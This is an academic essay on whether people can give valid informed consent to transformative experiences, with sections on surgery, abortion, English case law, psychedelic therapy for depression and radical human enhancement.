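Paul writes about people who decide for themselves, but in surgery someone else carries out the decision and has a duty to support it. British guidance requires doctors to establish that a patient can understand the relevant information and use it to decide. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon think this puts doctors in a dilemma. If they treat an operation as transformative, they have no basis for choosing what to tell the patient, because nobody knows what will matter to her afterwards. If they treat it as an ordinary operation, some amount of information should be enough, but they will never find it. In practice doctors treat it as ordinary, since no guidance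 covers transformative operations.

This understates what information can do. D could use the facts about speech and swallowing to compare surgery with dying, and to prepare for the first week. But Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon are right that doctors might mistake a patient's puzzling preference for a failure to understand, or wrongly assume that they have served her interests because the consent procedure went smoothly.

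They also consider a proposal to respect a patient's refusal if she can name a burden she will not accept, even when she cannot compare all her options. They doubt that this would work when a patient gives permission. A patient who cannot compare options might agree to whichever one the doctor described most clearly, and a doctor who preferred one option could exploit that. They suggest that doctors and patients might work out a decision together, or that patients might aim to make a choice their own, but do not develop either idea.

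Hofmann (2024), in *Undermining autonomy and consent*, extends the problem from treatment to disease. Disease radically changes many people's lives, and Hofmann argues that it meets Paul's criteria for a transformative experience. It can therefore make patients less able to decide rationally, which undermines respect for autonomy and informed consent. Hofmann calls this conclusion very uncomfortable and thinks such cases are limited in number but important.

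Patients do not usually choose to fall ill, which may make the problem smaller. In *Transformative Experiences, Anticipatory Regret, and Informed Consent*, Lanphier and Fyfe (2025) report Hofmann's suggestion that someone who is ill has already changed, and only has to choose a treatment by the values she now has. They reply that many diseases progress slowly, so the patient has to decide while she is still changing, and there may be no moment at which the change is complete. E's case supports them. The fire was over, but E had not come to terms with it, and each dressing change required a new decision.

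Hofmann finds the problem most serious for preventable disease, where a person's habits may lead to an illness that transforms her, and thinks this might justify doctors nudging people towards healthier choices. Lanphier and Fyfe agree that it might if the doctor has medical information the person could not otherwise get. They do not accept nudges that warn of regret, since a patient can think about regret without a doctor's help.

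### The dispute over abortion

The argument has also been applied to abortion. The ethicist Sanne Elisa van der Marck argued that moral debates about abortion should take account of what pregnancy is like, because pregnancy is a transformative experience. In *Unexpecting*, Räsänen (2025) replies that this would weaken the autonomy-based case for abortion rights. If pregnancy is transformative, only someone who goes through it learns what it is like. If she needs that knowledge to choose an abortion rationally, giving informed consent to one becomes much harder. Räsänen considers this consequence counterintuitive and presents it as a problem for van der Marck's argument.

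Even if one accepts its premises, the argument does not apply equally to everyone. Lanphier and Fyfe report that about 60% of abortions in the United States are for people who already have children, and most of these parents presumably know what pregnancy is like.

Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, objects that continuing a pregnancy is at least as unpredictable as ending one. Nobody asks for special consent procedures before a woman gives birth, and if not knowing the future invalidated one choice, it would invalidate both. This seems decisive against treating abortion as a special case. A pregnant woman cannot postpone the decision until she knows enough, because she stays pregnant while she waits.

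Sakr also argues that Räsänen sets a stricter standard for consent than the law does. The law requires disclosure and a voluntary choice, but it has never required a patient to predict how the decision will change her values, relationships or sense of self. If it did, hardly anyone could consent to major surgery. Sakr thinks patients need support that keeps uncertainty from distorting the decision, such as accurate information, counselling that does not steer them, and protection from coercion.

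People's later feelings do not resolve the dispute. Lanphier and Fyfe describe the Turnaway Study, which spent five years following people in the United States who had sought abortions. Those who were refused one and raised the child regretted the refusal less over time. This fits Paul's view that parenthood changes what people value, but it hardly shows that refusing them was right, since they might also have been content after an abortion.

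### What English courts have required

For adults, the English cases support Sakr. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a woman paralysed from the neck down asked doctors to switch off her ventilator. A spinal surgeon told the court that she could not give informed consent until she had experienced rehabilitation and life outside hospital, which might take two years. He had known several patients who, soon after their injury, wanted to die, but who later changed their minds and were grateful that doctors had ignored them. He accepted, however, that none of the patients in his own study had gone home on a ventilator. The judge called his requirement "unrealistic", because people must make even the gravest decisions without experience of the consequences. She found Ms B competent to refuse ventilation.

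In Pettigrew's terms, the surgeon wanted to give weight to values that Ms B might have in two years, while the judge considered only the values she had at the time. Ms B also pointed out a practical difficulty with trying rehabilitation first, which was that she expected it to be extremely hard to get anyone there to withdraw the ventilator if she still wanted to die.

A later case about contraception was even closer to Paul's example. A local authority argued that a woman must be able to envisage what caring for a child would involve before she could make a valid decision about contraception. The judge rejected this as unrealistic too, and required her to understand only the immediate medical issues.

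Courts have been stricter with adolescents. Black and colleagues examine three cases from the 1990s in which Jehovah's Witnesses under sixteen refused blood transfusions they needed to survive. One boy, E (not the burn patient), impressed the judge with his intelligence and knew he might die. The judge still found him unable to decide, because he did not fully understand the pain, fear and distress of dying. Neither his doctor nor the judge had told him how frightening the struggle for breath would be.

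Black and colleagues read the court in that case as requiring the boy to know what an outcome would feel like, and at least one of the other courts probably did the same. This is a narrow exception to Sakr's claim, because the cases concern refusals and whether a child was able to decide, which English law treats separately from whether the decision was informed. Judges' reluctance to let children become martyrs may also have influenced the rulings.

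Black and colleagues think that knowing what an outcome will feel like, or at least having a reasonable estimate, matters for rational choice at any age. They suggest that the law may still disregard it for adults, because adults' authority over their own lives deserves more deference. If they are right, judges have decided who bears the risk without solving Paul's problem.

### Valid consent to a choice that may not be rational

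Paul's argument is mainly about rational choice. She and Healy challenged the belief that people can rationally choose whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like. They wrote that they were not arguing that it is right or wrong to have a child (quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

The conclusion that consent is invalid requires a further premise, that a person can validly permit only what she can rationally choose. Medical law rejects this premise. Under English statute, nobody lacks capacity merely because she makes an unwise decision, and an adult lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents her from deciding. Black and colleagues point out that not knowing what a new experience is like is a limitation nearly everyone shares, not an impairment. The moral case for the law's position also seems good, because if adults could validly consent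 only to familiar experiences, someone else would have to make most of the important decisions in their lives.

Changing values still make consent harder to obtain properly. Dougherty's standard for valid consent requires a person to know roughly how bad the outcome could be, which is ambiguous when her values may change. D's surgeons described the losses accurately, but D may have judged them differently before and after the operation. It seems right to use the values a person has when she consents, since only those can help her take responsibility for the decision. But then the surgeon should tell her that her values may change, and how other patients' values have changed, because a reasonable person would want to know that. Consent also protects her less than usual, since she cannot tell whether she will still have the interests she is trying to protect.

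People facing the allocation decision should receive the same disclosure, and should also be told that others might gain if their values change. A surgeon rarely gains anything from a change in a patient's values, but those who benefit from a division of resources might gain a great deal if living under it made humans care less about their own share. People who had changed in that way might sincerely approve of the division when it was reviewed, but their approval would be poor evidence that the original consent was valid.

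## Psychedelic therapy: consent to an experience one cannot imagine

Surgeons could not tell D how a rebuilt mouth would affect D's outlook on life. Psychiatrists who offer psychedelic drugs have a similar difficulty, and a change of outlook may be part of how their treatment works. Researchers have studied these changes directly, so some of the philosophical argument can be checked against evidence.

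### The treatment and its after-effects

The classic psychedelics include LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms". According to *Multilevel Mechanisms and Clinical Efficacy of Psilocybin in Depression Treatment*, a patient in a psilocybin trial attends preparatory sessions, takes the drug under professional supervision, and later attends integration sessions to make sense of what happened. Every trial in that review combined the drug with this support, so the results cannot show what the drug does alone.

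Many patients have what researchers call a mystical or peak experience. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) lists its usual features: a sense of sacredness, an intensely good mood, the feeling that time and space have fallen away, and a conviction of having learned something without the usual evidence. The boundary between the self and the world may seem to dissolve. One patient reported knowing "what a grand piano feels like when it is played". *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) cites several studies in which an average of 76% of participants rated the experience among the most meaningful of their lives 6 to 14 months after their last session.

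Some people also change afterwards. Jacobs cites studies in which participants became more open to new experiences for weeks or months, and one in which a patient being treated for depression became vegetarian and remained so. In a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18% of participants reported changes in their values that they considered good, and 5% reported changes that they considered bad. For relationships, the figures were 25% and 7%. Most participants reported no change in their values, but 5% is a high rate for an unwelcome change.

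### Effects on depression

Most of the trials score depression on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which runs from 0 to 60. Four of the trials tested psilocybin in patients whom earlier treatments had not helped. *From Resistance to Redesign* describes a phase 2b trial in which 10 mg did no better than 1 mg. Compass Pathways, a company, has since run two phase 3 trials, the large trials that regulators rely on. RTTNews reported the results of COMP005, and European Biotechnology's *Compass Pathways clears second phase III hurdle for psilocybin in treatment-resistant depression* reported those of COMP006. The fourth trial, described in *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*, was a small feasibility study in England's National Health Service.

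| Trial | Patients | Main comparison | Extra fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2b | 233 | One dose, 25 mg or 1 mg | 6.6 points at week 3 |
| COMP005 | 258 | One dose, 25 mg or placebo | 3.6 points |
| COMP006 | 581 | Two doses, 25 mg or 1 mg | 3.8 points at week 6 |
| NHS feasibility trial | 60 | One dose, 25 mg or placebo | 10.4 points at week 3 |

The smallest trial found the largest effect, and the two largest found a benefit of less than four points. Kuntz (2026) reports in *NDA Submission Complete* that 39% of patients on the full dose in COMP006 improved by at least a quarter, though depression researchers usually count patients as responders only if their scores fall by half. Two other trials missed their main targets. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* reports that in EPISODE, 25 mg of psilocybin did not significantly outperform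 nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3. The other trial compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a standard antidepressant, in 59 people and found no significant difference on its main measure, according to *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)*. Patients can also usually tell whether they have had a full dose, so their expectations may have inflated the measured benefit.

Serious harm seems rare but does occur. In the phase 2b trial, some patients in every dose group had suicidal thoughts or behaviour or injured themselves. In COMP005, however, the safety board found no imbalance in suicidal thoughts between the psilocybin and placebo groups. Two participants in another trial had persistent anxiety.

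The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved any classic psychedelic. Compass completed its application for psilocybin on 9 November 2026, expecting a fast-track voucher to shorten the review to a month or two. Three days later Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the voucher programme, although a government spokesperson said it was continuing. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) says approval in 2027 is still possible. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the states would then have to reclassify the drug before Compass could sell it. Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reports that the non-profit Usona Institute has also filed an application, for major depression more broadly, but neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed this.

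Switzerland, Australia and Canada already let psychiatrists treat patients with psychedelics outside trials, under special permission. *Real-World Psilocybin Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Jungwirth, Westenhöfer and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the records of 19 Swiss patients who had one to four sessions.

### The argument that patients cannot understand

Jacobs thinks informed consent should stop doctors from treating people without permission and help patients choose treatments that fit their values.

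A patient can usually judge whether a treatment fits her values even when its outcome is uncertain. If an operation carries a small risk of infertility, she can consider how much she wants children and decide whether to accept the risk. Jacobs thinks a patient cannot do this with psychedelic therapy, for the reasons Paul gives about parenthood. She cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like or what she will value afterwards. Both matter to her decision, so she cannot meet the understanding requirement for informed consent.

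Jacobs thinks psychedelic therapy stands apart because it may change a patient's values when she asked only for relief from her symptoms. People who seek fertility treatment, by contrast, want the transformation it brings. Jacobs sees the strangeness of the trip as a lesser difficulty, since any mind-altering drug is new to someone who has never taken it. Jacobs's best example of an unsought change is a trial of psilocybin for people trying to give up smoking. They smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried to quit about seven times. Afterwards, those who succeeded often described quitting as one of the least important effects of the study.

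Jacobs objects to telling the patient that nobody can describe the experience and that it may change her, and then letting her decide, because doctors would not accept ignorance of such important facts with any other treatment. People do marry without knowing how it will change them, but a professional treating a vulnerable patient has a duty of care that a spouse does not.

Jacobs concludes that a well-prepared patient can still authorise the treatment, and that her consent is valid if the therapist hides nothing. Jacobs would nevertheless call her decision something other than informed consent, perhaps a "reflective commitment", because the patient cannot work out whether the treatment is right for her. On this view the therapy may go ahead, but the patient's agreement protects her less than it would before an ordinary operation.

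### Ordinary treatments with the same features

Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024) reply in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?* that there is little evidence of transformation in Paul's sense. Existing studies showed that psychedelics can have powerful effects, but none had tested for the features Paul describes or measured how often they occur.

McGuire and other colleagues then looked for those features in interviews with 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats (Neitzke-Spruill, Beit et al., 2024, *A Transformative Trip?*). Twenty reported insights that seemed out of reach without the drug, and 25 reported a change in their identity, values, desires or behaviour, most often behaviour. This is some evidence that transformation happens, but it does not show how often it happens to patients, because people who choose to attend a retreat may be unusually eager to change.

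Kious and colleagues also argue that transformation is a matter of degree. Nobody knows exactly what appendicitis is like without having had it, and a novel or a conversation with a stranger can change a person's values. Since nobody can tell in advance which experiences will do so, they doubt that "transformative" treatments are a distinct class that needs different rules.

But differences of degree can matter a great deal. Villiger, who also thinks patients can consent, points out that ordinary psychotherapy changes people over months or years, so they can stop if they dislike how they are changing. A single psychedelic session can have effects that are hard to reverse. It is also little like anything most patients have felt before, whereas someone who has had her appendix removed has a fair idea of what having her gallbladder removed would be like.

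The stronger objection is that Jacobs's argument would rule out too much. Patients cannot fully imagine life after an amputation, or with an electrode in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, yet hardly anyone doubts that they can consent to these treatments. Kious and colleagues conclude that consent requires adequate understanding, which is much less than complete understanding. Like Millum and Bromwich, they think consent can be valid when neither side knows about a danger, such as a toxin in the supply of a new diabetes drug. Jacobs already accepts this. The example also does not show that consent helped the patient choose well, since the drug poisons him.

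Kious and colleagues are more persuasive about changing values. A patient can decide without adopting her future values, by using her present ones to judge a range of possibilities, including some in which she wants different things. People who enter treatment for addiction do this when they hope to lose a desire. One of the three colleagues does not want to take psychedelics, mainly because they like their current values and expect the drug to change them. That seems a good reason to refuse, and it requires only a rough idea of the direction of the change.

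They also say that a person with no idea of the odds can consent by picking an option when she has no decisive reason for or against it. Dougherty would disagree, since the refugee in the collapsed shelter could also pick. Patients considering psilocybin now have better information than the refugee did.

### Knowing that the present is bad

Villiger argues that many patients can meet Jacobs's demanding standard, without disputing the standard itself. The argument starts from Paul's case of a blind saxophonist who is considering surgery that would let him see. He has built his career and his way of understanding the world around sound and touch, and he likes his life, so gaining sight might destroy something he values. A severely depressed patient, by contrast, knows that she wants to escape her present outlook, even though she does not know what the session will be like.

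The philosopher Rachel McKinnon makes a similar argument about gender transition. Many trans people know from experience that they will almost certainly be unhappy if they do not transition. Transition may not make them happy, but it can hardly make things worse, so it is rational to try even if nobody knows the odds.

Psychedelic therapy could make things worse, so Villiger adds that patients need a rough idea of four quantities. Treatment is a better choice than staying as they are if

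chance of improvement × size of improvement > chance of deterioration × size of deterioration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that therapy helps 10 patients in 100 who would not have improved otherwise, and leaves one in 100 worse off. A patient should then accept it unless she thinks the deterioration would be more than ten times as bad as the improvement would be good. She can judge that without imagining the trip. Paul allows scientific evidence to replace imagination in this way when the evidence is good enough, and calls this reflective replacement. It explains how someone who has never taken heroin can rationally refuse it.

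Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45% went into remission. In two groups of studies, with 250 and 110 participants, 0.9% of each group had negative symptoms after the session. The response and remission rates overstate the treatment's benefit, because some of those patients would have improved with the support alone. Later phase 3 results suggest a smaller benefit. For someone whose depression has not responded to anything else, the benefits probably still outweigh the risks, but by less than Villiger's numbers suggest.

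Villiger's argument also compares the therapy with doing nothing, although many patients have other options. A patient who hates her present state has a reason to try something, but that reason does not favor psilocybin over escitalopram. If two treatments offer similar relief and one might also change her values in ways she cannot foresee, she may reasonably prefer the other. The argument is therefore strongest for people who have run out of ordinary treatments. Villiger similarly says that smokers should usually try other methods first, because smoking may not make their lives bad enough for the argument to apply.

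A patient who wants to escape depression may not want to change in every respect. She may want to lose her hopelessness but keep her religion. Villiger regards transformation as part of the cure, but the patient cannot learn from a depression score which other parts of her outlook might change.

### When former patients are good witnesses

Jacobs thinks talking to former patients is worthwhile but cannot make the experience accessible to someone who hasn't had it, just as a monk cannot convey what a lifetime of near-silence is like. Jacobs adds that even if no vampire regretted the change, that would be less reassuring than it looks, because someone deciding whether to become one is also deciding who she wants to be.

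Villiger agrees that listening to former patients will not let anyone imagine a trip, but thinks it can help a patient understand how the strange experience relates to the relief of symptoms. It also prepares her for the session, since ego dissolution (the loss of the boundary between self and world) is less likely to surprise her if she has heard about it.

Testimony can also be evidence about outcomes, if the witnesses resemble the patient in the ways that affect the result. Trials have excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, or a family history of them, so a trial participant's good report is very weak evidence of how those people would respond. The setting matters too, and Villiger expects worse results where patients get less screening and support than in trials. A clinic that invited only its most enthusiastic former patients to speak would also mislead people, even if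 every story were true.

A past patient whose values changed during psychedelic therapy can still report facts that mattered to her before, such as whether she sleeps, has gone back to work or still thinks about suicide. Her verdict that the treatment was worth it is weaker evidence, because she may be judging by values she acquired through the treatment. A new patient who does not share those values could accept all the facts she reports and reasonably reject her verdict.

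The smoking trial shows how such verdicts can mislead. Villiger infers from the participants' later indifference to quitting that their addiction had probably not made their lives very bad. But they had already tried to quit seven times, so they presumably cared about quitting before the treatment. The treatment may have changed what they cared about, in which case their later ranking is weak evidence of how they felt when they consented.

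A change of values does not always make someone a less reliable judge. Depression distorts a person's outlook, and Villiger notes that treatment may restore the outlook she had before she fell ill. A recovered patient might then be a better judge of what she has always cared about than she was while depressed.

People may also be wrong about having changed at all. Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, cites a study of people who went to retreats to take ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. They reported inner transformation, but their friends and families did not see it. Kious and colleagues cite an earlier psilocybin study in which outside observers did notice improvements in behaviour that lasted up to two months. Clinicians could reduce both problems by asking patients before treatment what they would count as a success or a loss, then later asking them and people who know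 them well the same questions.

Caporuscio sees the ayahuasca study as a reason to worry less about consent. On this view, a session produces an epiphany, and any lasting change comes from choices made while sober in the following weeks, much as people fall in love over a series of meetings. If so, the person who signs the form is continuous enough with the person who makes those choices for the consent to be valid.

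This may be right for many patients, but it depends on how free their later choices are. Villiger notes that psychedelics may leave people more suggestible for some time after the session, when therapists help them interpret it. If the epiphany has already changed what a patient finds important, she will also make her sober choices by the new standard. On Caporuscio's account, consent to the integration sessions is therefore at least as important as consent to the drug.

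### Enhanced consent

Most participants in this debate want a fuller consent process than psychiatrists use for other drugs, whatever they think of Paul's argument. In 2021, William Smith and Dominic Sisti proposed "enhanced consent", with wording for clinicians to discuss with patients. Jacobs quotes its warning that "you may become more spiritual", whether or not the patient considers herself spiritual now. Smith and Paul Appelbaum suggested letting prospective patients talk to former ones.

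Jacobs would also tell patients that the session may be among the most meaningful experiences of their lives, that not everyone finds the experience good, and that their illness may later seem comparatively unimportant. Villiger would explain that the transformation is part of how the treatment works and that the evidence is preliminary.

Kious and colleagues recommend telling patients that the experience may be profound and change their values or beliefs, or may be disappointing or even horrible. They want educational material to include former patients with a wide variety of outcomes. Because treatment often involves several sessions, they recommend that clinicians seek consent again before each one, based on what the patient now knows and values.

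Renewed consent protects patients from a second session they do not want, but it cannot undo the first. Patients' values may also have already changed by the time they decide whether to continue. Jacobs quotes a remark that applies here, which compares psychoanalysis with religious conversion because afterwards "one doesn't want to be any different".

Fuller disclosure also has a drawback. Psychedelics seem to amplify expectations, so a patient who hears that she may feel at one with the universe may be more likely to feel it. Kious and colleagues advise clinicians to describe the range of possible outcomes and stress that nobody can predict which she will experience. Some trials have instead obscured details of the study design on the consent form to make it harder for participants to guess what they had taken. That might make the results more reliable, but it withholds information from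 people who already have trouble understanding what they are agreeing to.

### Past patients, measured results and a bad starting point

Villiger's argument works only because other people have already had the treatment. In a footnote, Villiger concedes that participants in many of the earlier trials probably could not have reasoned this way, since their own results became the evidence. If their consent was valid, it needed a different justification, such as the more permissive standard that Kious and colleagues defend.

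Data from many past patients can't adequately inform a new patient if nobody measured the outcomes she cares about. Researchers have tracked symptoms and adverse events fairly carefully, but they know much less about whether patients, before treatment, would have welcomed the new values they held afterward. A patient who cares only about relief from depression can therefore rely on the trials more safely than one who also wants to remain the person she is.

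She also needs to be in a situation she knows is bad, and this condition may be the hardest to meet in the allocation decision. Some people live in misery and might reasonably accept a large risk to escape it. Many others are more like the saxophonist, with lives they value and could lose. Nobody has yet lived in a world shared with digital minds, so nobody can tell them from experience what to expect.

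## Radical enhancement: consent when nobody has gone before

A patient considering psilocybin can find out how earlier patients fared, but someone offered a mind far beyond the human range would have nobody to ask. *Truly Human Enhancement* (Agar, 2013) calls an enhancement moderate if it raises an ability to a level within or close to what is now possible for human beings, and radical if the result greatly exceeds that. Running as fast as a cheetah or having an IQ of 500 would clearly be radical, while a drug that let a sprinter run the hundred metres in 9.2 seconds would be hard to classify.

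### An argument that the choice cannot be rational

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, argue that a rational and informed decision to enhance oneself may sometimes be impossible. They reason from three premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the person considers enough substantial information.
2. Nobody can get that information about a transformative experience before having it.
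3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

They call a choice rational if it serves the person's own values, so an enhancement that isn't rational to choose might still be good for society. They also make an exception for someone who mainly wants to explore a new state of mind or to change for its own sake, but advocates of enhancement rarely give those reasons.

The third premise is easy to accept for extreme cases. Lyreskog and McKeown borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a being as far beyond humans in thought as humans are beyond beetles. They also give the examples of minds that merge with one another and people who feel as much for distant strangers as for their own families.

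The second premise is harder to defend, and one of their own examples counts against it. A game-show contestant who wants to win as much money as possible must choose between two closed boxes, one orange and fluffy, the other purple and shiny. Their appearance alone doesn't help her choose. But if she learns that purple boxes on this show always hold the larger prize, she can rationally choose purple. A reliable record of earlier boxes is enough, even if she doesn't know what winning will feel like. A good record of earlier patients might likewise be enough for someone choosing a transformative treatment, which is roughly Villiger's view of psychedelic therapy.

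Many astronauts say that seeing the Earth from space changed their outlook, sometimes for the worse. After returning from the Moon, Buzz Aldrin could not find any project worth his effort, and he struggled with alcoholism for years. Lyreskog and McKeown think such reports make later astronauts less uncertain but cannot give them the experience in advance. They worry less about the loss of a limb than about radical enhancement, because researchers have collected many accounts of limb loss, whereas no human has ever had an IQ of 500. They compare our position on enhancement with that of people before the first spaceflights, who had no data.

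Lyreskog and McKeown's argument is therefore much stronger when nobody has had the enhancement before, because there is no record of other people's experiences to make up for what the person cannot imagine. Choosing an enhancement that many people have already had is like choosing to have a child, which Lyreskog and McKeown do not want to forbid. The comparison with spaceflight may even be too hopeful, since the first astronauts expected to come home soon with their brains unchanged.

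Lyreskog and McKeown do not want to ban transformative enhancements either. They suggest that a network of people should help with the decision, as parenting groups do for new parents. But a parenting group is useful largely because some of its members already have children. The first person to consider a radical enhancement could get advice from sensible friends, but none of them would know what living with the enhancement was like.

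They also think refusing rationally is easier than accepting, because a person knows her present life and what she thinks of it. That seems right as long as the world around her stays much the same. The argument is less helpful for the allocation decision, where every option may lead somewhere unfamiliar.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar believes that people who fully understood radical enhancement would turn it down. McBain's *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (2014) explains that Agar distinguishes two kinds of benefit. A better chess player wins more prize money, which is an external good because she could get money in other ways. She also has the experience of playing well, an internal good that only chess can give her. Agar thinks internal goods increase with ability up to a point and then decline. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement* describes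 his example of a brain chip that would let a player compete with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. She might win, but she would miss the experience of developing her talent over the years.

Agar attributes the decline to the limits of imagination. An amateur who has kicked a football has some idea of what Lionel Messi experiences, but nobody can imagine being a robotic super-Messi, so people value that experience less. Many other things people care about also assume human abilities. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar gives the example of Jane Austen's novels, which matter to readers because of what they reveal about human beings.

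Another part of Agar's case is more directly relevant to consent. Radical enhancement might change how a person evaluates her whole life, and the change might be rationally irreversible, meaning she could no longer see afterwards that it was a mistake. Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds but leave their memories intact. The victims adopt the aliens' values, feel much better without love or ambition, and try to convert everyone else.

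If everyone who had a certain enhancement praised it, Agar could say that we should expect such praise even if the enhancement were terrible. Testimony from the first people to have it would then do less to solve Lyreskog and McKeown's problem than one might hope. As with former psychedelic patients, the facts they reported would be better evidence than their judgments about whether the change was good.

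Agar also doubts that the person who consents would survive. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), he thinks autobiographical memories are crucial to identity, and that people reconstruct them using the mental abilities they have at the time. An enhanced person might find her old life too dull to be worth remembering. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this speculative psychology, since enhancement might just as well strengthen memory.

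Much of Agar's case is speculative in the same way, because nobody has yet experienced the losses he predicts, such as losing interest in Austen through radical enhancement. People can also gain a taste for difficult things without losing their taste for simpler ones, as in Bostrom's example of people who learn to enjoy Schoenberg and still like folk songs. But the point about rational irreversibility does not depend on Agar's predictions. It applies to good and bad enhancements alike, because a person's later approval cannot show which kind they had.

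### Bostrom's case that posthuman life could be good

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most existing humans. He defines a posthuman as a being whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything humans can reach without new technology. He sets aside whether enhancement would be feasible, safe or good for society.

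Bostrom begins with what people already want. They spend heavily on medicine and education, and people with more of an ability, who know best what that is like, often want still more. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% refused to shorten their lives at all in return for excellent health. The old are better placed to judge the value of a long life than the young, who often doubt that they would want to live so long. Bostrom also suggests that gifted musicians are at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music. He finds it implausible that further gains would stop being valuable just beyond the current human maximum.

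The evidence about old age is good, but Bostrom admits that his evidence about talent is anecdotal. He also admits that some people may have become gifted because they already wanted it more. The inference also extends a trend well beyond the range where anyone has observed it. Agar could accept everything Bostrom says about musicians and still expect the internal goods to decline beyond that range.

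Bostrom also considers a theory on which something is valuable for a person if she would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. On this theory, her values might already favour experiences she cannot imagine, much as a child who sees no point in romantic love may come to treasure it. But getting to know a posthuman life might change her values. It would then be unclear whether the theory describes what she would want or what her successor would want.

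In another argument, Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees vast plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains great riches. Bostrom argues that there are likewise far more possible posthuman lives than human ones, so it would be surprising if humans already had all the best ones. But a large unexplored territory probably contains great dangers too, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The tribe is also better placed to decide than people considering radical enhancement, because the sage has at least seen the land and nobody has yet lived a posthuman life.

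These arguments give people a good reason to investigate posthuman life, but they do not show whether the enhancement a particular person is offered would lead to one of the good lives. She needs some idea of that before she consents.

Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up, which changes a child enormously but hardly anyone considers a misfortune. He thinks a person's identity is most likely to survive if she changes gradually, keeps her old abilities, memories and relationships, and freely and competently chooses each step. The comparison is more useful for thinking about identity than about consent, because children do not consent to growing up and billions of adults can describe how it usually turns out.

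### Blackford on choosing for a whole society

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, asks how anyone could make such a choice. He doubts that any values have authority over people regardless of what they care about, and thinks people plausibly have no alternative to acting on their present values. Acting on present values still leaves room for change, because those values usually include some openness to it. Children want to become adults and students want to become doctors, even if they sense that they will care about different things afterwards.

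But children and students have examples to follow. Blackford uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration, such as training to be a doctor, and adventure, such as travelling around Europe to "find oneself". The first people to undergo radical enhancement could only be adventurers. Blackford calls their choice "doubly unknown" because it would transform them in a way nobody had yet observed.

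Societies face a similar problem. Citizens might adopt a policy they would have rejected if they had foreseen its results, and later welcome those results because the policy had changed their standards. Some countries can learn from others that changed earlier, but the first to change cannot. Blackford points out that liberal democracies have often been open to new values, and suggests we might be glad that our ancestors could not predict the results. If they had, they might have prevented the decline of many sexual taboos and of some old justifications for war.

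This example is less reassuring than it looks, because the values that lead us to approve of those changes came partly from the changes themselves. There are good reasons to welcome fewer justifications for war, but the case for the changes rests on those reasons, and our being glad of them adds little.

Blackford thinks radical enhancement is more worrying than earlier social changes because so much could change in a short time. He says that when the risks are this hard to specify, one can advise little beyond making the worst outcome less awful by present standards. Paul and Healy rejected a similar rule for parenthood, but the rule is easier to defend for a society that cannot estimate the odds and would impose the result on everyone. Blackford recommends starting with moderate enhancements and pausing regularly to review the results and decide whether to continue. He also wants enhancement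 to preserve the empathy that holds societies together.

### Whether small steps solve the problem

Brennan (2023) develops a detailed version of this approach in *Weak transhumanism*. Each generation would adopt moderate enhancements, live with them for a long time, and decide democratically whether to go further. After many generations, people might be radically enhanced by our standards, although nobody would have gone through a radical change. If the only available next step were radical, society would have to stop.

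Enhancing people in small steps is a good way to deal with ignorance of the effects. After each step, some people have experienced the change, and the next step is similar enough for them to have some idea of what it would be like. Long pauses between steps would give scientists time to notice harm. Brennan accepts that people could still pass an unknown tipping point, where one more moderate change has drastic effects, but thinks the pauses make this less likely.

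Changing values are a harder problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society's values lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and that its citizens will accept any future society whose values are within 10 points of their own. The first generation is at 0, and each enhancement moves values up by 8 points. Every generation finds its own step acceptable and approves it, so after five steps society has reached 40, even though the first generation would have rejected every result after the first step.

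It may also be unclear which enhancement to refuse. Brennan considers the objection that nobody can say how many moderate enhancements make a radical one, just as nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap. He replies that people can recognise clear cases of both without an exact boundary. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that radical enhancement exists, but it is less useful to voters who want to stop before they reach it.

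Values also drift without any enhancement, and few people think their ancestors should have had a veto. How the change comes about seems to matter. A woman might be content for her great-grandchildren to disagree with her after hearing arguments and having experiences that she could, in principle, have understood. She would have more reason to object if an implant made them stop caring about something. We can't tell these cases apart from a series of votes, because either kind of change could produce sincere majorities. Small steps therefore hide the problem if people treat the last generation's approval as consent to the whole series of changes.

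Brennan's conditions create a further difficulty. To keep adults from changing too much at once, he would give some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, and would measure a person's starting point only from the age of two. This protects adult identities, but the largest enhancements would go to people who could not consent to them. Their parents and fellow citizens would decide for them, using values that earlier enhancements had already shaped.

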